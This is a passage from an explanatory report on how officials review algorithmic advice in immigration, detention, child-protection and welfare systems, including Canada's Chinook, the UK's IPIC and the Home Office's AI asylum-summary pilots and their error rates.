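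Chinook can also generate refusal notes from standard wording. Officials who open the program see a reminder that the spreadsheet does not replace the documents, and that they should write their own note if the standard one does not reflect their reasons. The advice is sound, but standard wording takes seconds to insert, while an individual explanation requires the official to read the evidence and respond to it. An applicant may not be able to tell from the refusal alone whether the official considered the file and found that a standard reason fitted, or barely looked at it.

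### What the courts examine

Applicants can ask Canada's Federal Court to review a refusal. Since the Supreme Court's *Vavilov* ruling in 2019, judges ask whether the decision was justified, transparent and intelligible, and, separately, whether the procedure was fair. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) traces how the Federal Court has applied these tests to applications processed with Chinook.

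In *Haghshenas* (2023), a man who had been refused a work permit argued that artificial intelligence had helped to decide his application through Chinook. Justice Brown found on the evidence that a visa officer had made the decision. He also held that a decision's reasonableness does not depend on whether the department used artificial intelligence. In *Raja*, later that year, the applicant argued that the speed of Chinook had made the process unfair. He lost because he had no evidence that the tool had caused the official to miss an important point or had denied him a hearing.

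Applicants have done better when they challenged the reasons for a refusal. In *Safarian* (2023), the official's notes on a study permit application consisted largely of standard language that seemed to come from Chinook. Justice Grammond accepted that officials may use such language, as long as the court can understand their conclusion and see that they considered the facts. He found these reasons illogical and set the refusal aside.

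Justice Grammond took a similar approach in *Khosravi* (2023). The applicant had explained in some detail why she wanted to change career and how her studies would help, but the official's reasons did not meaningfully respond. He held that the official had not adequately considered her plan. He did not find that Chinook had caused the failure, but the ruling leaves room for a challenge if a tool gives officials a truncated view of an application.

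The fullest discussion is in the Federal Court's *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024), which concerned the refusal of a study permit and a related visitor visa. The applicants argued that Chinook had improperly restricted the official's discretion, and that they had received too little information about its role. Justice Battista set the refusals aside because the official had doubted that the proposed course made sense for the study permit applicant's career without dealing with her detailed evidence about her education, work and business plans. The judge did not find that Chinook had restricted the official's discretion, or that it had a sufficient connection to the error.

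The department systematically deletes working material that Chinook generates. Justice Battista decided that the court did not need this material, because the mismatch between the evidence and the reasons was clear without it. But he cautioned that deletion might not be best practice, particularly where a file had risk indicators. *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the legal blog Administrative Law Matters, says applicants are entitled to learn "not much at all" about the technology.

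Deletion matters more when the written reasons look sensible. A word flag might make an official suspicious, and the official might then find a sensible reason to refuse. To challenge the flag, the applicant would need evidence that it affected the decision, as the court required in *Raja*, but the department may have deleted the only record of it. Moayyed says she has seen mentions of risk indicators in officials' notes only a handful of times in thousands of cases. Officials may rarely use the indicators, or records of their use may not survive. The same problem can arise with triage. During a 2021 pilot for partner applications, the department purged the reports its triage model had produced for officials, according to Meurrens Law.

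In *Luk* (2024), Justice Aylen of the same court held more generally that using algorithms to process applications does not in itself breach procedural fairness. Karas and Asadi, writing in July 2026, discuss no ruling on Chinook later than *Mehrara*.

Judicial review therefore gives officials a reason to explain refusals properly, but only some applicants can use it. Jagannathan describes it as costly and adversarial. An applicant who wanted to attend a wedding next month has little reason to pay for a court case that will end long after the wedding.

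### What applicants say, and the department's reply

Most applicants never see the assessments or reach a court, so they ask each other what happened. Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration in September 2025. They used software to group the posts by topic, then read the groups most closely related to visitor visas. One post they quote describes a traveller with a four-hour layover in Canada who was refused. The stated reason was that his assets were insufficient for the purpose of the trip. He had declared 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stay, and his friend asked if that wasn't enough.

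Other users answer such questions by comparing cases. They recommend proof of property or a letter from an employer, and warn against mentioning any wish to immigrate. Some ask whether holding an American visa speeds up a decision. Das and colleagues conclude that the department has made the system understandable to its reviewers but not to the people it affects. They add that applicants with unusual circumstances get less help from other users, because fewer of them have had a similar case. They also note that guessing at hidden criteria may encourage some people to misrepresent their situation. Officials would then have more to verify, which could lengthen the queue.

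They also argue that applicants start from unequal positions, depending on nationality and where they apply, and that the official assessment overlooks the effects of waiting. The posts are good evidence that people worry about these things, but they can't show that nationality changed anyone's result, because the researchers had no access to the files.

The sample is small and unusual. Only about 5% of the posts, roughly 160, were in the groups concerned with visitor visas. Satisfied applicants have less reason to write on Reddit, and the data did not include deleted posts. Das and colleagues do not treat the posts as representative of public opinion. At least one passage they quote, about a second permit for a time-sensitive job offer, seems to concern work permits rather than visitor visas.

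The applicants' confusion is also difficult to attribute to the algorithm. Their posts rarely describe the software, and the earliest appeared in June 2021, months before the department extended the system to most countries. An official working without the software could have sent the layover traveller the same letter. Comparing these posts with posts from before 2018, or with posts by applicants to a country that does not sort applications this way, might separate the effect of automation from the ordinary secrecy of visa decisions.

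When Jagannathan asked the department about the study's findings, it replied that officials assess every application fairly and consistently, whatever the country of origin. It said its tools are "primarily rules-based", work under human oversight and do not make or alter decisions. It pointed to its published assessments and Canada's public register of AI systems, and said that refused applicants receive written reasons and can ask for reconsideration. It also said that officials may not use generative AI to decide applications, although the Toronto Star had reported in March 2026 on a refusal that cited invented job duties.

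The claim that the tools do not make decisions conflicts with the department's website, which lists the visitor visa tool under "Automated decision making" and describes it as approving eligibility. "Rules-based" is accurate but leaves out that some of the rules came from machine learning. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a question in Parliament, classified the visitor visa system as using artificial intelligence. But the 2026 briefing for the minister says that the department does not use "intelligent automation", which the briefing defines as using AI for learning and decision-making.

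Written reasons and reconsideration protect applicants whom an official has refused, but they do little for those still waiting in the slower queue, who have no refusal to contest. Yameena Ansari, another lawyer Jagannathan interviewed, says that applicants cannot formally challenge how the software sorted them, and that the records they can obtain contain no simple note of whether it sorted them.

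## How officials treated algorithmic advice in deployed systems

Canada's immigration department keeps its software's analysis from the officials who decide visitor visas. British enforcement staff, American detention staff and child-protection workers in Pennsylvania see the software's advice and can override it. Records from those three systems give some idea of how staff respond to advice when the consequences are real. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government removed most of the human checks, so that evidence concerns what happened without them.

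### What an override rate can mean

The override rate is the share of recommendations that officials reject. A department can easily calculate it by comparing the software's recommendations with officials' decisions. But the rate depends on both how often the software is wrong and how carefully officials check its recommendations, and a department rarely knows either.

In the table, four invented departments each receive 1,000 recommendations.

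| Department | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | Override rate | Errors in final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 18 | 2 | 2% | 4 |
| B | 200 | 4 | 16 | 2% | 212 |
| C | 100 | 90 | 110 | 20% | 120 |
| D | 200 | 180 | 20 | 20% | 40 |

How often officials override software does not show how well they review its recommendations. Departments A and B both report an override rate of 2%, but A has excellent software and careful officials, while B has poor software and officials who accept almost every recommendation and reject the rest more or less at random. Officials in C and D both reject 20% of recommendations. In D they remove most of the errors, but in C they leave more errors than if they had accepted everything.

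In the earlier notation for the override condition, the rate is qf + (1 − q)d. Because this single observed number depends on three unknowns, q, f and d, measuring it more precisely will not determine their values.

The department also influences the rate directly by deciding how much work it takes to disagree and what the software may recommend.

### The UK's enforcement tool

Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) searches the Home Office's records for people on whom immigration enforcement staff might act, and recommends a next action for an official to consider. The fullest official account of it is in *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection and freedom of information regulator. IPIC runs on business rules written by the Home Office. The rules start from the widest possible pool of records, and each one includes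 or excludes records that meet certain conditions. Managers can then narrow the results to suit their priorities, and the software lists the remaining records in order of priority. An official accepts a recommendation if the action seems appropriate and otherwise rejects it.

Rejecting a recommendation takes officials more effort than accepting it, because they have to give a reason only when they reject it, according to *Automating the hostile environment*, Privacy International's analysis of training material that the campaign group obtained through freedom of information requests. Officials also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International asks what would stop an official with a backlog and a target from accepting whatever the system recommends.

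Suppose an official receives 60 recommendations a day and doubts six of them. If explaining each rejection takes five minutes, rejecting all six takes half an hour, while accepting them takes almost no time. The official will probably still reject the absurd ones. The extra work matters more for the borderline ones, where a tired official can easily decide that the recommendation may be right.

Requiring officials to explain rejections could show managers which rules are failing and discourage officials from rejecting recommendations out of favouritism or habit. The Home Office could keep these benefits and also require explanations for acceptances, by asking for a one-line reason for every decision or for reasons on a random sample of acceptances.

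The Home Office told the ICO that it encourages staff to reject inappropriate recommendations and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. It also said that accepting a recommendation doesn't carry out the action, because an official still has to enter it in the main casework system. This is a fair reply to part of the criticism, since accepting may take more work overall than rejecting, and the second step gives the official another chance to think. But someone who has already clicked "accept" may treat that step as data entry.

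The Home Office's published answers don't show which of these happens more often. They don't include an acceptance rate or say how many acceptances were right. The department checks its data and business rules every year by sampling, but this tests whether a rule works as written, not whether officials notice when it produces a bad result.

#### What the tool is used for

The two sides also disagree about what IPIC recommends. Privacy International found references in the training material to EU Settlement Scheme cases (applications by EU citizens to stay in the UK after Brexit), bail conditions and "returns", meaning removals. The Home Office says the tool only suggests which case an official should take up next, and plays no part in decisions on applications to enter or stay, removal directions, bail or bail conditions. A requester argued that the training guide indicated a wider use, but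 the ICO disagreed.

Both descriptions could be accurate, because a recommendation to consider someone for removal affects whose removal officials consider but doesn't decide who is removed. Privacy International's *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* lists separate IPIC training guides for staff who deal with reporting and offender management and for the Interventions and Sanctions Directorate, so several kinds of enforcement team apparently use IPIC.

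Prioritisation also limits what an override can do, because officials can reject only the recommendations that appear on their list. If the software doesn't list a case because a mistaken record keeps the file near the bottom for two years, the log will contain no bad recommendation or missed override.

Like Canada's immigration department, the Home Office keeps the details of its rules from the people they affect. It argues that migrants who knew the criteria could arrange to be a low priority. The requester replied that knowing what a tool recommends doesn't reveal how it reaches that result, and that migrants would also need to control the facts it uses to manipulate the outcome. The ICO sided with the Home Office on this too.

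#### The 2025 complaint

On 18 August 2025 Privacy International asked the ICO to act against IPIC and a second tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool. The second tool helps officials decide whether someone on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*. It uses an automated "harm score" to set the minimum time on the tag. It can also recommend moving the person to a device that isn't fitted to the body but requires biometric checks several times a day. Home Office figures show more than 1,700 reviews with the tool over 80 days in 2023, about 21 a day.

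In *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, Privacy International says that unclear guidance and "design nudges" encourage staff to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, and that some decisions may therefore count as solely automated. It also says that the Home Office gives migrants no coherent account of how it uses their data, lacks a clear legal basis for the processing, and failed to carry out a lawful data protection assessment. It wants the ICO to issue an enforcement notice stopping the Home Office from processing personal data with either tool.

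In a statement published by Privacy International, lawyers who act for migrants said that the Home Office was clearly using IPIC in decisions about people in immigration detention, and that officials sometimes accepted its recommendations without giving reasons. Missing reasons are to be expected, since the interface doesn't prompt officials for them. Without reasons, neither the detainee's lawyer nor a judge can tell whether an official thought carefully before accepting a recommendation.

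The Home Office can cite the ICO's 2024 notice, in which the ICO accepted that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool, involves no profiling and only makes recommendations. However, the ICO issued that notice nine months before the complaint and was deciding a narrower question, whether the Home Office could withhold information. It relied on the department's explanations and user guides. The guides are good evidence of what the department tells officials to do, but weak evidence of what officials do in practice.

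Computer Weekly reported in August 2025 that the ICO was investigating, but quoted no statement from the regulator. As of early October 2026, the ICO does not seem to have ruled publicly on the complaint. An ICO spokesperson has said only that the regulator is "actively engaging" with the Home Office on immigration activities, according to Biometric Update's *ICO reprimands UK Home Office over border watchlist errors*. The Home Office's general position has not changed. When campaigners at Open Rights Group criticised IPIC and other tools in a new report, the department replied that artificial intelligence does not replace human decisions, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*.

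#### Officials who could not correct the record

The ICO reprimanded the Home Office over a related problem in a different system, Helios, which in October 2024 replaced an older platform for checking watchlists at the border. A dedicated team had corrected mistakes in the old system as they came up. In Helios, only the owner of the original data could correct a record, and the Home Office gave border staff no proper way to tell the owner about a mistake. It also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it virtually impossible to identify the record to correct (ICO, *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*).

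In the first ten days, staff sent 87 requests to the old team, which could no longer change the relevant records. The Home Office introduced a temporary reporting form a year later, in October 2025. By March 2026 staff had reported more than 6,500 incidents through it, and the department had removed around 5,000 incorrect records.

Before the form existed, a manager who counted reported errors could have concluded that the data were fairly clean. A low override rate can mislead in the same way. An official who sees that a traveller is the wrong person may be able to let them through, but the traveller will face the same check on the next trip unless someone corrects the record.

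### The US detention tool

When US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests someone it wants to deport, it often has to choose between detaining and releasing them while the case continues. In 2013 it finished introducing software across the country to help with this choice, called the Risk Classification Assessment. The software used facts such as criminal history and family ties to score a person's danger to the public and risk of absconding. It then recommended detention or release, or left the decision to a supervisor. Officials could depart from the recommendation with a supervisor's approval. The law required detention for some people whatever their score.

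Reformers had hoped the tool would reduce detention, as similar tools had helped to do in criminal courts. In *The Immigration Detention Risk Assessment*, Noferi and Koulish (2014) examined its method and early results, which they obtained through freedom of information requests, and did not expect detention to fall. They argued that the tool would make a system that detained too many people look scientific. In *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention* (2015), the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the assessment was time-consuming and not effective in determining whom to release or on what conditions.

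*Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) traces ICE's later changes to the tool's scoring and argues that they pushed its output towards detention. The most direct change came in 2017. After President Trump ordered the agency to detain more people, ICE removed the tool's option to recommend release. The agency confirmed this change to Rosenberg and Levinson, who reported it for Reuters in *Trump's catch-and-detain policy snares many who have long called U.S. home* (2018). A spokesman pointed out that staff could still override the software.

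Between 2013 and June 2017, ICE's New York office released about 47% of the people whom its risk assessment tool had classed as low risk. From June 2017 to September 2019, it released about 3%. These figures come from the office's records, which lawyers used in *Velesaca v. Decker* (2020), a case in a federal court in New York. Judge Alvin Hellerstein found that the detainees were likely to show that the office had adopted an unlawful policy of releasing almost nobody, and he issued a preliminary injunction against the policy.

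These are release rates, not override rates, and the difference matters. Imagine 100 low-risk people in each period. Suppose the software first recommended release for all of them, and officials released 47. The override rate was then 53%. If the software later recommended detention for all 100 and officials released three, the override rate fell to 3%. Anyone who looked only at agreement with the software would see a great improvement, although the number of low-risk people in detention had risen from 53 to 97. (The real tool did not give everyone in the low-risk group the same recommendation, so the actual override rates would have been different.)

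The New York figures also show that before mid-2017 officials detained more than half of the people whom the software rated low risk, though the law may have required this for some of them. Officials were evidently willing to depart from a low risk rating, which counts against the common assumption that automation bias leads them to follow the software. This could reflect good judgement, but officials also have an incentive to detain. If they release someone who then commits a serious crime, the case may make the news, while hardly anyone hears about a person who was detained for four months but would have attended every hearing.

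The software's share of the later fall is hard to determine because the agency changed the tool and told its staff to be stricter at around the same time. Officials following those instructions might have detained nearly everyone even if the software had still recommended release. But the software clearly gave detainees no independent protection, because the people who set the policy for officials also controlled the scoring, and they changed both.

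The records can't show whether overrides improved detention outcomes because, as with refused visa applicants, nobody learns what a detained person would have done if released. A study of released people alone could find that officials' release decisions were excellent and still miss every unnecessary detention. Bond hearings are a partial check because an immigration judge reviews the case, but the judge doesn't know what the person would have done either.

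### The child-protection score in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016. When someone calls the county's hotline to report possible child abuse or neglect, a worker decides whether to send an investigator ("screening in" the call). The tool uses county records to estimate the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home, and shows the worker a score from 1 to 20. The score doesn't reflect what the caller said. For the highest scores, investigation is the default, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to screen out the call.

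For a time, a technical fault caused the live system to miscalculate some of the model's inputs, so workers saw scores that differed from those the model should have produced. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, could later calculate the correct scores and compare them with those shown to workers. This let them test whether workers treated wrong scores differently from right ones, without relying on invented cases or on participants who knew they were in an experiment.

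After the county introduced the tool, the workers' decisions moved closer to its scores, so they weren't simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was a wrong estimate of risk, even when going against it required a supervisor's approval. They therefore met the override condition of rejecting wrong advice more often than right advice, which any reviewer must do to be useful.

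This is the best evidence from any of the four systems that officials can catch mistakes in real work. The workers may not have realised that the software was faulty. They may just have looked at one family at a time and found that the score didn't fit. It probably helped that they had other information to compare it with. They had heard the caller's account, which the model lacked, and could look up the family's history in the county's records. If the software had miscounted earlier reports about a child, a worker who opened the file could see the true number.

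The workers managed this even though the software gave them a score without explaining how it had reached it. That fits the experiments in which explanations made little difference. It suggests that a department that can make only one improvement should give officials independent access to the facts rather than an explanation of the model.

In this study, a score was "wrong" if the fault made it differ from what the model would otherwise have shown. Even a properly calculated score can be wrong about a family, for example because poor families use more public services and so appear more often in the county's records. The study doesn't show that workers could detect that kind of error, which affects many cases in the same direction and doesn't stand out in any one case.

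#### Disagreement and race

In a later study covering a longer period, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) analysed four years of decisions made with the tool and interviewed the workers. If the county had followed the scores alone, the rate of investigation would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With the workers' decisions, the gap was 9 points. The workers said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations.

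Workers disagreed with the scores about a third of the time, according to Ho and Burke's report on this research for the Associated Press, *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* (2022). That figure depends on the score chosen as the cutoff for recommending an investigation, because a score of, say, 12 out of 20 doesn't recommend anything by itself. The county had set a default only for the highest scores, and overrides of that default are a much smaller category than these disagreements. The county called the comparison hypothetical, since it had never meant the tool to decide alone.

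Whether the smaller racial gap is a benefit depends on whether the extra investigations of Black families would have been unjustified or would have protected more Black children from danger. The study's results on accuracy are less clear than its results on disparity, partly because the tool's measure of success is removal from home. The authorities decide whether to remove a child, so a biased removal would count as a correct prediction. Screening out a call also makes a later removal less likely, whether or not the child is safe, because no investigator visits.

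*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County's Child Welfare Office* (2019), an earlier study by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, evaluated whether the whole process had improved. It found a moderate increase in accuracy among children whose cases the county investigated and a small decrease among those it screened out. These results are mildly encouraging about the tool and the workers together, but they can't separate the effect of the overrides from that of the scores.

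In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues studied how the workers decided when to rely on the score. Workers drew on details that the model didn't capture and on their own beliefs about what it could do. They also noticed that the model predicts events over the next two years, while hotline workers are mostly concerned with whether the child is safe now. And they felt pressure from the organisation about how they used the tool. Some of the disagreement in the data therefore came from the difference between the model's target and the workers', and making the model more accurate on its own target wouldn't remove it.

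### Robodebt

Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was the Australian government's programme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits. A person's benefit depended on what they had earned each fortnight. The welfare agency compared the earnings people had declared with the tax office's records, which gave a total for the year or for a period of employment. If the two didn't match and the person supplied no further evidence, the software divided the total evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt.

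Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half, truthfully declaring no earnings. Their tax record would show A$26,000 for the year. The software would divide this by 26 and count A$1,000 as earned in every fortnight, including the 13 on benefits, so it would flag A$13,000 as undeclared income. For someone with steady wages all year, the same calculation gives the right answer, which may be why it looked harmless.

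The Robodebt algorithm used simple arithmetic, and its flaw was easy to see. Lawyers in the social services department had also warned in 2014 that the law did not allow this kind of income averaging, because entitlement depended on actual fortnightly income. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), from a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, describes how officials went ahead anyway, and calls the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

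Before the scheme, officials investigated each mismatch individually. They could ask an employer for payroll records, or notice that the tax office and the welfare agency had listed one employer under two names and so counted the same wages twice. This took time, and they handled around 20,000 cases a year. The online system that started in 2016 sent out roughly that many notices a week. Most of the increase came from dropping the officials' investigations and asking recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier.

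An override rate for this system would mean little, since for many debts no official reviewed a recommendation before it took effect. In practice, any override had to come from the recipient. Someone who had moved house and missed the letter, or whose former employer had closed, had no realistic way to provide one, and the software used the average when they did not respond.

Officials inside the agency noticed the errors. Colleen Taylor, who worked on compliance, told the commission that she had raised her concerns with the agency's leaders in 2017. She could see individual errors that the old process would have caught, but she had no power to stop the method that produced them. This differs from automation bias, in which reviewers trust a machine's output too readily.

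External review didn't stop the method either. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside some debts because an average did not prove what a person had earned in a particular fortnight. The agency neither appealed nor changed its practice, so each ruling corrected only one case. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level of review, so other recipients couldn't learn from them. The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for a debt only in November 2019, shortly before it conceded in the Federal Court of Australia that one such debt was unlawful.

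When the same court approved a settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021), Justice Murphy recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it. The commission also heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

Human review would have prevented much of this, because an official who asked an employer for payroll records would not have needed an average. But staff handled the cases when the scheme began in 2015, and they too used averages when recipients did not supply the evidence. Officials whose instructions say that an average is good enough will also approve unlawful debts, though more slowly than an automated system.

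### How a department could find the errors officials accept

The software fault in Allegheny was useful because it produced a set of cases in which someone knew the advice was wrong, which an override rate doesn't provide. Departments can look for such cases without waiting for a fault. The most direct method is to take a random sample of cases in which officials accepted the recommendation and have experienced officials decide them again without seeing the software's advice or the original decision.

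Suppose a department does this for 300 of 10,000 acceptances and finds that 12 were wrong. The estimated error rate is 4%, or 400 cases in total, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.3% to 6.9%, or 230 to 690 cases. That is imprecise, but it would be enough to immediately distinguish Department A from Department B in the table.

Reviewers who work from the same incorrect record as the first official will repeat the mistake. The department should therefore obtain fresh evidence, such as an employer's confirmation of income, for at least part of the sample. It should also recheck some cases that the software never recommended for action.

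The Home Office could test its interface in the same way. For three months, it could require a randomly chosen half of its teams to write a short explanation when they accept an IPIC recommendation as well as when they reject one. If those teams rejected no more recommendations than the others, Privacy International's worry about the design would look weaker. If they rejected noticeably more, the department would need to recheck a sample of the extra rejections, because officials might also reject more good recommendations when accepting takes as much effort as rejecting.

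A recheck is harder to interpret where the official has a real choice, because two careful people can disagree about which case deserves attention first without either making an error. For IPIC's prioritisation of cases, the department could measure how often reviewers and officials disagree and whether disagreements are more common for some nationalities. In Robodebt, by contrast, reviewers could have agreed on a wrong decision, because following the agency's instructions would have meant confirming the debts. People doing a recheck therefore need the authority to ask whether the instructions are lawful.

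## Trials and errors of generative AI in immigration files

Officials using the systems described so far could see a recommendation and reject it. Generative AI, which writes new text in response to a request, is entering immigration work in a less visible role. The UK Home Office uses it to summarise asylum interviews and search country policy, and Canada's immigration department uses it to create summaries. Both governments say it does not make decisions, but an official who relies on a summary judges the case partly on the software's description of it.

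### How a summary can change a decision

These tools run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next words. A model can write a fluent summary of a long document, but it can also leave out something important, change a detail, or add a claim that is not in the original, an error usually called a hallucination.

Suppose a woman seeking asylum says on page 12 of her interview transcript that the police came to her house in March. On page 41 she corrects this to May, because the interpreter had misheard her. Her written statement also gives May. If an AI-generated summary includes only the first answer, she looks inconsistent, and the official may doubt the rest of her account.

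An official who doubts a claim in the summary can search for it in the transcript. But an official who has seen only the summary has no reason to look for the correction on page 41, and would find it only by reading the transcript, which is the work the summary was supposed to shorten. The power to override is little help, because there is no recommendation to reject. For omissions, d (the share of wrong advice that officials catch) depends almost entirely on whether they read the original.

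A search tool has a similar effect, because it selects which passages of policy the official reads. The Home Office's country notes already condense many other reports, so Open Rights Group argued in a January 2026 briefing that the search tool produces "summaries of summaries".

### The Home Office pilots

The Home Office tested two tools in 2024 and published the results in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Asylum Case Summarisation condenses interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Asylum Policy Search is a chat tool that finds and summarises the department's information about conditions in asylum seekers' home countries. In each pilot, the department compared officials who had the tool with others who didn't.

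| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Period in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The 23 minutes saved was 32% of the time officials spent reviewing transcripts, which implies that each review took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. With policy search, officials saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while writing the decision.

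Such savings are plausible, but their size is uncertain. The department chose the offices because they were available, and the officials recorded their own times. The evaluation doesn't mention random assignment, so the officials with the tools may already have been faster or keener.

Officials had mixed views of the summaries. In the survey after the first phase, 77% of respondents said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information. The evaluation also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, which would be six people if the figure comes from the same survey of 26 respondents. The department discarded the second survey because only six people answered it.

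One complaint was that the summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers had left these references out to keep the pilot technically simple. Adding them would let an official check a doubtful claim in a minute or so, but would not show what the summary had omitted.

#### How the department checked decision quality

Reviewers examined a sample of decisions from both groups and recorded the results in Calibre, the department's quality assurance tool. The pass rate was similar in both groups, and reviewers linked none of the failures to the summary tool. The evaluation does not report how many decisions they examined or what the pass rates were.

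The samples were too small to rule out a moderate decline in decision quality. If 90% of decisions normally pass, checking every logged case in the summary pilot would have given reviewers an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about ten percentage points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. They checked fewer cases than that, so their chances were lower still. The evaluation's conclusion that the tool "did not impact on decision quality" is therefore too strong.

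None of the officials interviewed about the summaries felt that the tool had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence that it hadn't, because an official who never learned about an omission couldn't report being influenced by it.

Specialists checked every summary before officials in the pilot saw it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and officials handled those cases in the usual way. The quality check therefore covered decisions made with screened summaries, and can't show what happens when officials receive unscreened ones.

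Full screening would be hard to keep in a national rollout, because a specialist has to read the transcript to find an omission. Counting the 9% of cases that get no benefit, the tool saves an average of about 21 minutes per summary. If a specialist takes longer than that to check a summary, the department loses staff time overall. The evaluation doesn't report how long the screening took, but officials without the tool needed about 72 minutes to review a transcript.

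### What replaced the screening

*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that all asylum caseworkers received the policy search tool in July 2025. The summary tool followed in April 2026. Earlier that month, an MP had asked about the accuracy and error rates of AI in asylum work, and the Home Office minister Alex Norris replied a week before the summary tool's launch with figures from the 2024 pilots (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026).

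Norris was asked separately how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. In his answer of 28 April, also on Parallel Parliament, he described no check on summaries before officials use them. He said that officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that quality reviewers ask whether the official considered every document submitted. Specialists continue to test the policy search tool, and officials can report errors to a dedicated inbox. A similar approach for the summary tool, which had gone live the day before, was still "being set out".

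Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published on 12 October 2026 after a six-month investigation, reports that specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July and found a higher error rate than in the earlier pilot. The group also says there is no quality assurance for the summaries. Since the department does check a few, this presumably means that nobody routinely checks a summary before an official uses it.

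Illingworth, an academic who writes a newsletter on AI, reports that 45 of 203 checked summaries (22%) failed. The 95% confidence interval is about 17% to 28%, so the increase from 9% in the pilot is unlikely to be due to chance. But the Home Office has not published its marking form or the sampling results. Its checkers may have applied a stricter standard than in the pilot or chosen harder cases, and a failed summary would not necessarily change a decision.

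If these rates hold generally, about 220 of every 1,000 summaries would fail a check, but specialists would look at only three of the 1,000 and find less than one failure on average. Checks on that scale can help the department monitor the tool, but for nearly every claimant the only safeguard is the official's own reading of the transcript.

The minister's assurance that officials read everything is hard to reconcile with the 23 minutes saved. Officials may read the whole transcript as carefully as before, then use the summary instead of rereading it when they return to the case weeks later. The evaluation supports this to some extent, since officials described the summary as a refresher. But they may also skim the transcript because they think they already know what it contains. Using the summary as a refresher is fairly safe, but skimming the transcript because of it is not, so the department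 should find out which is more common.

The failed summaries offer one way to do this. If officials had already used some of them, the department could check the resulting decisions to see whether the officials had noticed the errors. This would resemble the Allegheny study, in which a technical fault produced a set of scores known to be wrong.

#### A change of model

The Home Office has publicly described the technology only as a large language model. Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* reported that the summary tool used a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4. Illingworth, relying on documents obtained by Open Rights Group, says both tools now run on GPT-4o, a later model. If the department switched models after the pilot, the pilot's 9% figure may not apply to the current tool.

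Even GPT-4o is now several generations old. A current model might well make fewer mistakes, so the 22% for this tool doesn't show the best the technology can do. But a new model would also make different mistakes, so the department would have to test the tool again.

The model's summaries also depend on its instructions, which the Home Office has refused to publish. Illingworth wrote his own instructions and ran them a hundred times to show how the output changes. His test can show that one interview may produce different summaries, but not how much the Home Office's summaries vary, because his instructions may differ from the department's.

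### The legal objections

A legal opinion from March 2026 argues that the department's use of these tools could be unlawful. The barristers Robin Allen KC and Dee Masters, who helped produce it, told The Independent that the danger arises when tools lack adequate safeguards. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, a legal information service, the opinion warns that officials may fail to consider important evidence because the summary omits it, or may base a decision on a material error of fact. The opinion points out that no safeguard requires officials to check the summary against the original.

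Norris's answer only partly addresses this. Officials' duty to read the evidence doesn't require them to compare the summary with it. An official who reads the summary on Monday and the transcript on Tuesday could easily miss that one has March and the other has May.

The opinion also argues that asylum seekers should be told when officials use AI in their cases and given access to its output, neither of which happens at present. Illingworth notes that claimants may correct the record of their interview but never see the summary of it.

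Showing claimants the summary would probably be the easiest way to find harmful omissions. The woman in the earlier example knows she corrected the date and has good reason to look for the correction. She has less reason to report an omission that helps her, so the department would still need its own checks. Many claimants would also need an interpreter or a lawyer to read the summary with them, which would use up some of the time saved.

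The opinion is a legal argument, not a court ruling. Open Rights Group has gone further and called on the Home Office to suspend both tools, as the Electronic Immigration Network reports in *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. The evidence on errors supports at least a restriction. For example, the department could give officials the summary only after they have read the full transcript. Officials could still use the summary to refresh their memory, but they would first learn about the case from the transcript.

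#### A policy note nobody could find

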